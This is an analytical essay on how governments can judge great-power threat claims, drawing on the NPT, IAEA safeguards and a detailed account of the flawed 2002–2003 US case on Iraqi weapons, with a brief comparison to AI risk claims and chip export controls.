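# Politicized threat assessments and the credibility of great-power risk claims, from weapons of mass destruction to AI

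## Why governments must judge threats they cannot see for themselves

A risk claim is a public statement by a state or company that a danger exists, made to support some action or restriction. Powerful states have long made such claims about other countries' weapons programmes, and some now make them about artificial intelligence. The claim usually comes with a request, such as to vote for sanctions, stop selling a machine, admit inspectors or give up a line of research. The state or company making the claim (the claimant) may have evidence from satellites, intercepted messages, informants or laboratory results. The government that has to respond (the receiving state) often has only a small intelligence service, a few diplomats in the right capitals and press reports.

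A government that cannot verify a threat for itself can err in either direction. If it believes a false claim, it may give up trade and technology for nothing, or vote for a war. If it rejects a true one, it may help a neighbour build a bomb. Abstaining rarely avoids the problem, because votes and export licences have deadlines and doing nothing also has effects. Secrecy makes the judgment harder, because outsiders cannot distinguish a claimant that withholds evidence to protect an informant from one that has no evidence. The claimant's motive is also less informative than people tend to think, since a state that truly fears a weapon would ask for the same restriction as one that wants to hold back a rival.

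### The nonproliferation bargain

Most of the experience with such claims comes from nuclear weapons. A 1968 treaty sets out which of its members may have them. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise in Article II never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

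In return, the states without nuclear weapons get two things. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

In this exchange, the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons binds much more firmly than the promise to disarm. Inspectors can check whether a country without weapons is keeping its promise, but the disarmament promise is only to negotiate, with no deadline and no inspectors. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Article X allows any member to leave on three months' notice, so a government can worry that a neighbour will build up its nuclear industry inside the treaty and then leave.

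Many members of the treaty think the five nuclear-weapon states have not done their part on disarmament. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five afterwards that they were wrong to expect others to keep their nonproliferation obligations while neglecting their own obligations to disarm. A dispute between the United States and Iran was a major reason the final draft failed. But Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, reported that the five, despite their quarrels, had worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals from the draft.

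The countries that most often ask others for restraint are reluctant to accept it themselves. A state that receives their warnings can reasonably treat this reluctance as evidence about their motives, but it is not evidence about whether some other country is building a bomb. Diplomats often confuse the two questions.

### What inspectors check and what they are told

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections. Under an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement, much of the work resembles bookkeeping. A state reports what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare those reports with the plants' records, verify the stock, take environmental samples, attach tamper-proof seals and leave cameras running.

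Bookkeeping can catch a state that diverts nuclear material it has declared, but it is much less effective when the state never declared the material. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) traces the agency's change of method to the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from its inspectors. That discovery led to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement that gives inspectors access to every part of a country's nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste sites, usually on 24 hours' notice. It also led the agency to rely more on information from outside the inspections, most of it public and some of it secret.

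Coverage is still uneven. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2025). The agency's strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, with no sign of anything undeclared. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency had drawn that conclusion for 75 states and was still working toward it for another 63. Many of the remaining states have little or no nuclear material. Even so, when a government asks whether a particular country is hiding something, the inspectors often cannot yet say.

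The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the fullest official account of the intelligence the agency receives from member states. States send the agency around 700,000 accounting entries a year about their own nuclear material. What it calls third-party information, which one state or organisation volunteers about another country, is "a very small part" of the total. This includes reports of suspicious purchases, refused exports, and whatever intelligence services have collected. The agency said that some of this information lacked credibility when checked and some proved accurate, but it gave no figures for either.

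Third-party information can matter a great deal even when it is a small share of the total, because the first hint of a hidden plant seldom comes from the accounts of the state that hid it. The claim in Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, that such information lay behind almost all the decisions in which the agency's board found a state in breach looks too strong. Romania's new government itself reported what its predecessor had concealed, and in North Korea the agency's own findings helped to raise the doubts. The underlying complaint about relying on such information has more merit. Hibbs describes how a country may degrade photographs of a suspect site before handing them over, which protects its methods but makes the pictures harder to authenticate. On these questions, inspectors are partly in the same position as the receiving state, because they have to judge evidence that someone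 else selected.

Russian diplomats called the system "intelligence-driven", and Iran's ambassador described it as a way for Western countries to pry into the security of weaker ones. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a demand that the agency disclose the source of any outside information and defend it in open debate, so that an accused state could answer. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, replied in remarks quoted by Crisis Group that the agency "does not take any information at face value" and tests it against everything else it holds. The agency also takes its questions to the accused state first. These protections are real, but outsiders mostly have to trust that the staff apply them well. Full disclosure would make the process fairer, but the agency would probably receive less intelligence, since few intelligence services would share a report that they expected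 to become public.

### Why enrichment is ambiguous

Inspectors can see a uranium enrichment plant and still not know what it is for, because the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons.

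The overlap is greater than those percentages suggest. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, a plant has to remove roughly 825 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 175. Reaching 90 percent then requires removing only about 167 more, leaving 7 in 8. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, and their effort does not track the atom count exactly, but well over half the work toward weapons material is done by the time uranium is fit for a power station, and almost all of it is done at 60 percent. Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the US strikes of June 2025, according to an IAEA calculation cited in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026).

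A nuclear power programme and a weapons option can look alike for years but differ in purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also makes this distinction, since Article IV protects nuclear activity for peaceful purposes. Governments have to judge purpose from other evidence, such as warhead designs, secret sites, odd purchases, or stocks of nuclear material that no reactor needs. Even evidence that weapons work has stopped answers only part of the question. US agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme, but the finding did little to ease concern about its enrichment, according to CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*.

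### What an intelligence estimate is

A judgment about purpose usually reaches the public as an intelligence estimate, a written judgment by intelligence agencies about something they do not directly know. The best-known kind is the US National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the American agencies' joint judgment on one question and records dissents. Iran Watch's *National Intelligence Estimate, Iran* (2007) reproduces the agencies' description of NIEs as their "most authoritative written judgments". Authoritative here means that the agencies stand behind the text, even though they could not establish its subject as fact.

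Even insiders can misread the wording of estimates. Sherman Kent, who shaped American estimating in the early Cold War, gives an example in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*. A 1951 estimate had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When the State Department's head of policy planning asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner had assumed much lower odds.

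US agencies now tie words such as "likely" to numbers. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99 percent. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, which is much higher than most readers would guess.

Confidence levels measure how good the basis for a judgment is, rather than how likely the event is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. ODNI's *Iran* (2007), the published findings of an NIE, used "high confidence" when the agencies had high-quality information or a question that allowed a solid judgment, and warned that such judgments could still be wrong. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible but not corroborated enough. Low confidence meant that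 the information was fragmentary or questionable, or that the agencies had serious doubts about the sources. Because readers confuse the two scales, the 2015 directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The confusion extends to the agencies themselves. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, found that agencies agreed on the three confidence labels but not on the criteria for assigning them. All gave sourcing the most weight, but only some considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in many products. A state that receives a "high confidence" judgment therefore learns that the agencies think well of their evidence, but it should still ask how many independent sources there are and how much of the judgment rests on assumption.

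### Honest error and politicization

An estimate can be wrong because the evidence was thin and the analysts guessed badly. It can also be wrong, or do harm while being roughly right, because of politicization, which is the distortion of an estimate, or of its public use, to suit a policy. Outsiders can easily confuse the two. The US and British claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war proved false, and people still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

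Pressure on analysts corrupts their estimates. An essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) distinguishes crude bullying from subtler signals, such as officials repeating a question until analysts understand which answer would be welcome. Analysts can also bend a judgment toward their own preferences without any outside pressure. A government that receives an estimate and suspects pressure gains little from reading it more closely, because the judgments in it may already be distorted. Older estimates are more useful, particularly those from before the policy took shape, and so are the views of agencies whose governments want something different. The essay gives two symptoms to look for: unusual certainty on a murky question, and a failure to reconsider when contrary evidence arrives.

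Officials can use intelligence selectively without altering the analysts' work, by quoting the reports that help them and ignoring the rest. The essay calls this "neglect" and reserves "politicization" for manipulation of the intelligence itself, but the effect on a government that receives the claim is much the same, because it sees a skewed sample. The remedy is to ask for the whole estimate, including dissents, and for the reports that pointed the other way. A claimant may have good reasons to refuse, but if it shares three alarming reports and will not say whether any reassuring ones exist, that is still some evidence of selective sharing.

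Officials who overstate a threat in public may have a sound and complete estimate but claim more than it supports. They drop caveats and phrases such as "we judge that", and they present a possibility as a fact. This is the easiest distortion to detect once any fuller version is available, because a reader can compare the two texts. It also calls for the mildest response, which is to disregard the speech and keep the estimate. A government that dismisses the estimate as well, out of irritation at the speech, may be discarding good information.

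Honest error needs a different remedy. The claimant believes what it says and may be entirely open about its reasoning, so demanding candour achieves nothing. New evidence helps if it comes from a source that does not share the claimant's assumptions. In nuclear cases, that source has usually been inspectors on the ground.

### The same position with AI

Governments outside the leading AI countries now face similar requests. A few companies, in even fewer states, hold the strongest models (frontier AI) and most of the evidence about what those models can do. Warnings of catastrophe from these companies, and from officials who share their concerns, are used to support export controls on advanced chips and proposals to slow AI development. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several compare chips to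 weapons-grade material because both are physical inputs that a few suppliers can withhold. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", would have its members regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and restrict key inputs to countries that stay out. It deliberately resembles the NPT. Hatz also records a recurring objection that a club of advanced states would harden the divide between members and outsiders.

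In some ways, a state is worse placed to judge claims about AI than claims about nuclear weapons. AI is software with uses across the economy, it is harder to detect than a reactor, and no international inspectorate has a right to enter AI laboratories. Many AI warnings also concern what the technology may do later, whereas a nuclear accusation usually concerns something another country is already doing in secret. Some AI warnings come from the companies building the technology.

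In either field, a receiving state can judge a claim in steps. It first compares the claim with the evidence offered for it, then considers the claimant's record and motives and what other governments concluded from the same material. That gives it a rough probability, which it should adjust according to who wrote the estimate, who dissented, and what the public version left out. Next it looks for a check that the claimant does not control. It will usually have to decide while still uncertain, so it also needs to work out which restrictions it could accept now and reverse later if the claim turns out to be wrong.

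## Comparing a claim with its evidence in Iraq, 2002–2003

Iraq is a rare case in which outsiders can check a risk claim against the claimant's own evidence. After the 2003 invasion turned up no weapons of mass destruction, US inquiries published much of the material behind the case for war. Readers can now trace claims in speeches to the informants or shipments they were based on.

The US case against Iraq had four layers. The first was raw reporting on what informants said, what satellites photographed and what Iraq tried to buy. The second was the classified National Intelligence Estimate of 1 October 2002, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). The third was an unclassified White Paper on the same subject, which the Director of Central Intelligence published three days later. The fourth was speeches by President George W. Bush, Vice President Dick Cheney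 and Secretary of State Colin Powell. Most foreign governments saw only the White Paper and the speeches before the war. The White House released the estimate's key judgments in July 2003, but the CIA withheld nearly all the rest. A copy it released in June 2004 had text on only 14 of 93 pages, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004).

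The administration began making its public case about Iraq's weapons before the intelligence agencies started their joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). Bush later appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to explain the intelligence failure. The commission's *Case Study* (2005) found that the White House asked for the White Paper in May 2002. The Senate did not ask for an NIE until September, and it allowed three weeks for work that normally took months. Cheney had already told a veterans' convention on 26 August that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Officials speaking that early could draw on older agency papers, but not on the NIE.

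### Words that disappeared before publication

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the estimate and the White Paper line by line. In the estimate, the agencies "judge" that Iraq's biological weapons programme is active and larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. The White Paper states this as fact. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller, in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), counted five key findings that lost "we judge" or "we assess" in this way. The White Paper also left out the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. In the estimate, the agencies conceded that they had "little specific information" about the chemical weapons stockpile before estimating its size at 100 to 500 tons. The White Paper gave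 the size as "a few hundred metric tons" and omitted the concession.

The White Paper also made dissent less visible. Air Force intelligence, which had the main responsibility for analysing drones, doubted that Iraq was building its small drones chiefly to spread biological or chemical agents, and thought reconnaissance more likely. The White Paper gave the view of "most analysts" and did not mention the Air Force.

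The White Paper's most important omission for a government deciding whether to support a war was probably about Iraq's intentions. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces a box from the estimate that listed the agencies' confidence in their main findings. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it would probably have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence about whether Saddam Hussein would attack the United States covertly or share weapons with al-Qaeda. The estimate added that Baghdad "for now" seemed to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. The White Paper omitted both the box and that judgment, and added the phrase "potentially against the US Homeland" to the claim that Iraq could deliver biological agents.

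Officials gave innocent explanations for some of these changes. The national intelligence officer who oversaw the White Paper told the committee's staff that he had removed "we" for style, since nobody knew whose name the paper would carry. Colleagues said they avoided publicising disagreements between agencies because Iraq might learn which cover story sounded plausible. The explanation about style is weak, because a 1998 white paper on Iraq had used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt with words like "probably" and "apparently". But not all the cuts made Iraq look worse. Mathews and Miller note that the White Paper also omitted a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents.

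The table traces three claims through all four layers.

| | Aluminium tubes | Mobile germ laboratories | Uranium from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reporting | Iraq tries to buy tubes that match its own rockets | About 100 reports from one informant, one each from three others | Three reports from a foreign service, later traced to forged papers |
| Classified estimate | "Compelling evidence" of a nuclear effort, say most agencies; the Energy and State Departments disagree | Iraq "has" them, on the word of several sources | Iraq is "vigorously trying" to buy; success unconfirmed; the State Department finds the claim "highly dubious" |
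| White Paper | "Most" specialists say centrifuges, "some" say conventional weapons | Iraq has them | No mention |
| Speeches | Cheney is certain; Bush mentions only centrifuges; Powell admits a dispute | Powell cites an eyewitness and three other sources | Bush cites the British government; Powell leaves it out |

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy. They obtained samples when a shipment was stopped abroad. The tubes could form the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets. They might also work as rotors in centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed.

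The case for rockets was that Iraq already made one, the Nasser 81, from tubes with the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness as those it now wanted. Iraq had declared this rocket to international inspectors in 1996. According to US rocket engineers cited by the Silberman-Robb commission, Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had also used that alloy in rockets.

CIA analysts answered that the tubes resembled old centrifuge designs, including the only aluminium-rotor machines Iraq had built without much foreign help. They also thought Iraq was demanding more precision and paying more than a rocket needed. A contractor managed to spin one tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute.

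Specialists at the Department of Energy, which holds most of the US government's nuclear expertise, were unconvinced because they thought the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled for centrifuges. Tests at Oak Ridge, one of the department's laboratories, showed that such tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. A prototype centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 did four to five times as much enrichment work. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the poorer machines to make material for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country with a secret weapons programme had ever run, but an army could easily use that many tubes for rockets. The price did not point to centrifuges either, since Iraq was paying at most $17.50 a tube and an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a similar one made to looser specifications. The department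 also pointed out that inexperienced engineers copying someone else's design often specify more precision than they need.

The State Department's intelligence bureau, known as INR, sided with Energy, but the estimate still said that "most agencies" supported the centrifuge view. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that two of the four agencies in that majority, the National Security Agency and the agency for satellite imagery, collect intelligence but do not analyse it from all sources. The agencies that do were evenly split, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supporting the centrifuge view and Energy and State opposing it. The majority therefore depended on counting the two collection agencies.

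Asking the experts would not have settled whether Iraq's aluminum tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, said the tubes were poor material for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, though the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. In September 2002, the CIA rejected an officer's suggestion to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because it held that the tubes were for centrifuges.

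By then the theory had become very hard to disprove. If Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts took this for a cover story, which suggested to them that Iraq had something to hide.

The White Paper first said that the tubes "could be used" in centrifuges, which nobody disputed but which established very little about their purpose. It then said that "some" specialists thought Iraq probably wanted them for conventional weapons, without disclosing that these included the government's own nuclear experts. Cheney had said in a television interview on 8 September that the government knew "with absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb. Bush, in Cincinnati on 7 October, spoke of tubes for gas centrifuges and did not mention rockets. Powell was the most candid of the three. He told the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 that experts disagreed, then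 argued that the tubes' tight specifications showed they were for centrifuges.

### The mobile laboratories

The caveats on the claim that Iraq was making germ weapons in trucks and railway wagons disappeared mainly inside the classified system, before anything was written for the public. In December 2000 a US intelligence report said that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but added that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001 a CIA centre judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. A year later the NIE stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. A state that obtained the full estimate would have found the dissents on the tubes, but it would have been about as badly misled about biological weapons as a reader of the White Paper.

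The single source was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany, whom US agencies called Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and refused to let the Americans do so. The Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA branch that handled human sources, passed on almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not try to vet him, because it saw itself as a "conduit" and left the judging to analysts. The analysts could judge only whether his story was technically plausible, which it was. The estimate then described him as a defector the agencies found "credible". According to the Silberman-Robb commission, the word apparently meant only that his story was plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that someone had vouched for him.

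Three other informants seemed to back him up, with one report each. In May 2002 the DIA warned that one of them, supplied by an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, which was used in the NIE and then in Powell's speech.

There were warnings about Curveball as well. An American who met him briefly in 2000 noticed that he had a severe hangover and spoke excellent English. The Germans had given his lack of English as a reason to keep Americans away. In April 2002 another allied service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to defeat satellite surveillance.

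In the autumn of 2002 a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be making things up. In December the division's staff argued against relying on him, but a CIA analyst who knew the technical material defended him and prevailed. The division chief says he warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, and told George Tenet, the director, on the night before Powell's speech that the reporting had problems. McLaughlin and Tenet deny this. The commission was confident that some version of the doubts reached McLaughlin, and found no evidence that anyone passed them to Powell.

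Powell had spent days at CIA headquarters taking doubtful material out of his draft. At the UN he described an eyewitness who had supervised one of the plants and was present when an accident killed twelve technicians. He very likely believed this. Foreign diplomats who trusted Powell because he was known to be careful had judged him correctly, but his sincerity did not make the claim reliable, because nobody on his side had examined the source.

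### Uranium from Niger

The White Paper left out the uranium claim, but a later speech restored it. In late 2001 and early 2002, an Italian intelligence service had sent the CIA three reports, one with the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement by Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about the claim. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but recalled that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999. He took this to mean uranium and let the subject drop.

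The NIE mentioned the uranium reports in its main text but not in its key judgments, and the agencies wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had obtained any uranium. INR's view that the claims were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex about sixty pages later. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA also had the claim removed from an earlier speech by Bush. On 28 January 2003, Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had recently "sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". This was an accurate account of what Britain had published the previous September, but attributing the claim to Britain hid the doubts of Bush's own agencies, none of which asked the White House to remove it.

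An Italian journalist had given copies of the papers to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. INR soon warned that they looked suspicious, but the CIA did not examine them for months. When the IAEA received copies, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. They contained wrong titles and misspelt words, and they placed a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the three reports in April 2003, after the invasion. Britain maintained that it had other evidence, and an official inquiry under Lord Butler accepted in 2004 that the British statement had been well founded.

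### What the searchers found, and why the agencies were wrong

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a search team of about 1,500 people, inspected sites, reviewed documents and questioned scientists. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Two trailers that American officials had initially presented as germ laboratories were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and found a record of Iraq's embassy in Nairobi turning down an offer of uranium from a Ugandan businessman.

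The group judged that the tubes were for rockets, although Iraq had been accepting lower-quality tubes for the same rockets while it tried to import precise ones. It attributed this to bureaucracy and fear: engineers whose boss demanded quick results tightened the specifications to look busy fixing an accuracy problem. The agencies had been right that Iraq was building missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit. The group also concluded that Saddam had never stopped intending to make chemical weapons again once sanctions ended.

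Investigators discredited Curveball's account by talking to his family and former employers. His office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there, and he had been outside Iraq at the time of the fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May.

Both American inquiries blamed the agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the estimate's major judgments overstated the underlying reporting or lacked support in it. It described "group think" among analysts, who had expected Iraq to restart its programmes after UN inspectors left in 1998 and read every ambiguous purchase as confirmation. It also described "layering", in which each new assessment built on earlier ones without including their uncertainties, as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reported.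 After 1998 the CIA had no human source of its own inside Iraq reporting on the weapons.

The Silberman-Robb commission reached a similar conclusion but was more sympathetic to the analysts' initial suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, and US agencies had badly underestimated its nuclear programme before 1991, so it was fair to suspect that Iraq still had some weapons. The mistake was to become so sure of this that analysts wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have them. The commission thought the agencies might not have been able to discover the truth, which only a handful of Saddam's advisers fully knew, but should have been "less wrong" and much more open about how little evidence they had. That seems a fairer standard than expecting them to have said that Iraq was disarmed.

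### Whether politics distorted the intelligence

The commission found that no analyst had changed a judgment under political pressure, and every analyst its staff questioned said the same. The Senate committee likewise found no evidence of coercion, including during Cheney's visits to the CIA. But the commission also said that it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments", so its finding does not cover their speeches. Media Matters (2006) quoted that statement to rebut commentators who claimed the commission had cleared Bush of lying.

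The timing of the errors supports the commission's conclusion. Analysts had begun to raise their biological assessment in 2000, before Bush took office, because of Curveball's reports. The CIA formed its view of the tubes in the spring of 2001, before the September 11 attacks and well before the campaign for war. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), concluded that pressure played a small role. He found the agencies' inferences plausible given Saddam's past behaviour, and thought better methods would have made the estimate less confident without reversing it.

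Joshua Rovner's essay for FPRI argues the opposite, citing a change in analysts' tone in 2002. Until that summer, he says, analysts were frank about how little they knew. Then officials began asking the same questions repeatedly, and the estimates became more certain without much new evidence. For instance, the upper figure of 500 tons of chemical agent came from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the first Gulf War. Rovner also reports that when a CIA officer tried to pursue reassuring information from Iraq's foreign minister, someone at headquarters replied that it was no longer about intelligence but "about regime change". The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) had been more cautious, saying that the same shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

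Some of the best evidence for Rovner's view comes from the commission's own report. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of the Niger reports, which no other agency relied on much. Its analyst denied any pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not. The intelligence officer for the Near East described a "zeitgeist" formed partly by the belief that war was coming, though he too denied that it had dictated the conclusions. Analysts could have sensed which answer would cause trouble without anyone giving an order. Asking them whether they bent to pressure is a poor way to detect that kind of influence, since they may not have noticed it and would have reason not to admit it.

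That intelligence officer was Paul Pillar, who had also overseen the White Paper. After retiring, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He also publicly regretted his part in the White Paper. He argued that the agencies' mistakes did not cause the war, because the White House had not asked them whether to fight.

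Congress did not examine the speeches until 2008, after the parties had argued for years over whether it should. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) found that claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons largely matched what the agencies believed. Statements about nuclear weapons had some support, but they "didn't convey the disagreements", according to a congressional official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*. The report was harsher about claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. John Rockefeller, the committee's Democratic chairman, said that the administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". Defenders such as the conservative blog Power Line replied that leading Democrats,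 including Rockefeller, had seen the same intelligence and made similar claims. This is a good reply to the charge of lying, but it doesn't show that the intelligence supported the statements.

British inquiries made a similar distinction. Butler found no deliberate distortion, but said that the government's September 2002 dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence and omitted warnings about how weak that intelligence was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reported in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, but found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. Rovner is more critical, quoting a Downing Street press officer who suggested issuing the dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, Britain's senior assessment body, because it "makes it more interesting to the media".

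It remains partly unresolved whether analysts were pressured, but pressure was probably not the main cause of the errors about tubes and laboratories. Officials undoubtedly overstated the nuclear evidence in public, which is enough to make the nuclear claims a case of politicization whether or not analysts were pressured.

### Warning signs, before and after

A foreign ministry with no secret intelligence could have noticed several things before the invasion began on 20 March 2003:

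- The White Paper admitted that "some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, and did not identify them. Newspapers had already reported a dispute inside the US government.
- Cheney had declared in August that there was no doubt. The agencies' own public paper came out in October and contained no description of its sources or of how confident they were.
- Bush attributed the uranium claim to the British, not to his own agencies. Powell dropped it eight days later.
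- Powell showed drawings of the mobile laboratories, based on what informants had said. He had no photograph of one.
- In early March the IAEA told the Security Council that the Niger papers were forgeries and that the tubes were probably for rockets. Washington did not revise its case.

Other facts would have been more damaging, but outsiders learned them only after the war:

- The Energy and State Departments had rejected the centrifuge theory in writing. The agencies also had low confidence in their judgments about whether Saddam would attack the United States.
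- Nearly all the reporting on mobile laboratories came from one man whom US intelligence had never questioned, and officials inside the CIA doubted him.
- The DIA had identified another of Powell's sources as a fabricator nine months before the speech.
- Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks more than a decade earlier, which the American agencies did not know either.

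## How other governments and inspectors judged the Iraq claims

Several governments received much of the American intelligence on Iraq before the war, and some of their analysts did not believe it. Later inquiries and released documents show what analysts in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands wrote at the time. Canada stayed out of the war, Australia sent troops, and the Netherlands gave political support without sending any. All three depended heavily on their allies for information about Iraq's weapons, but they could also read the public reports of UN inspectors, who worked inside Iraq for almost four months before the invasion.

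### Canada

Canada's main assessments came from the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, a small office that served the prime minister and senior officials. Alan Barnes, who ran its Middle East and Africa division at the time, later studied its record and summarised his findings in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*. At the end of August 2002, days after Vice President Cheney declared that there was "no doubt" about Iraq's weapons, the secretariat led the drafting of a joint Canadian assessment. Analysts could not be certain that Iraq had destroyed everything it held in 1991, but they thought any remaining chemical agents or missiles would be very few and probably unusable. They saw no convincing sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons.

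The Canadians reasoned that a revived nuclear programme would need a much wider range of equipment and materials than the scattered purchases Washington cited, and that Iraq could hardly have hidden all of it. They found biological weapons harder to judge, because laboratories are easier to hide, and they could not dismiss reports that Iraq might have the smallpox virus. They kept checking new intelligence over the following months and found nothing credible that changed their view. They also told senior officials when American speeches went beyond the evidence.

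Canadian analysts had no better information than the Americans. Sayle (2010), in *But he has nothing on at all!*, a history of Canada's decision, reports that Ottawa received the informant Curveball's claims about mobile laboratories and the intelligence behind Britain's claim that Iraq could use weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes. Barnes attributes the different conclusions partly to different starting assumptions. Many American analysts expected active programmes and attributed missing evidence to good concealment. The Canadians assumed that Saddam Hussein wanted the weapons eventually but might have suspended the work, so they could consider that evidence was missing because there was no programme.

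Barnes gives most weight to the absence of political pressure. The Canadian government did not want to use the assessments to win public support, and he says that no minister or political aide tried to shape them. Some officials did push the secretariat to move closer to the American view. They feared losing access to US intelligence, and asked why anyone should trust a tiny office over agencies with vastly greater resources. Their fear of losing access was reasonable, since the United States sharply reduced the intelligence on Iraq that it shared for several months after Canada declined to join the war.

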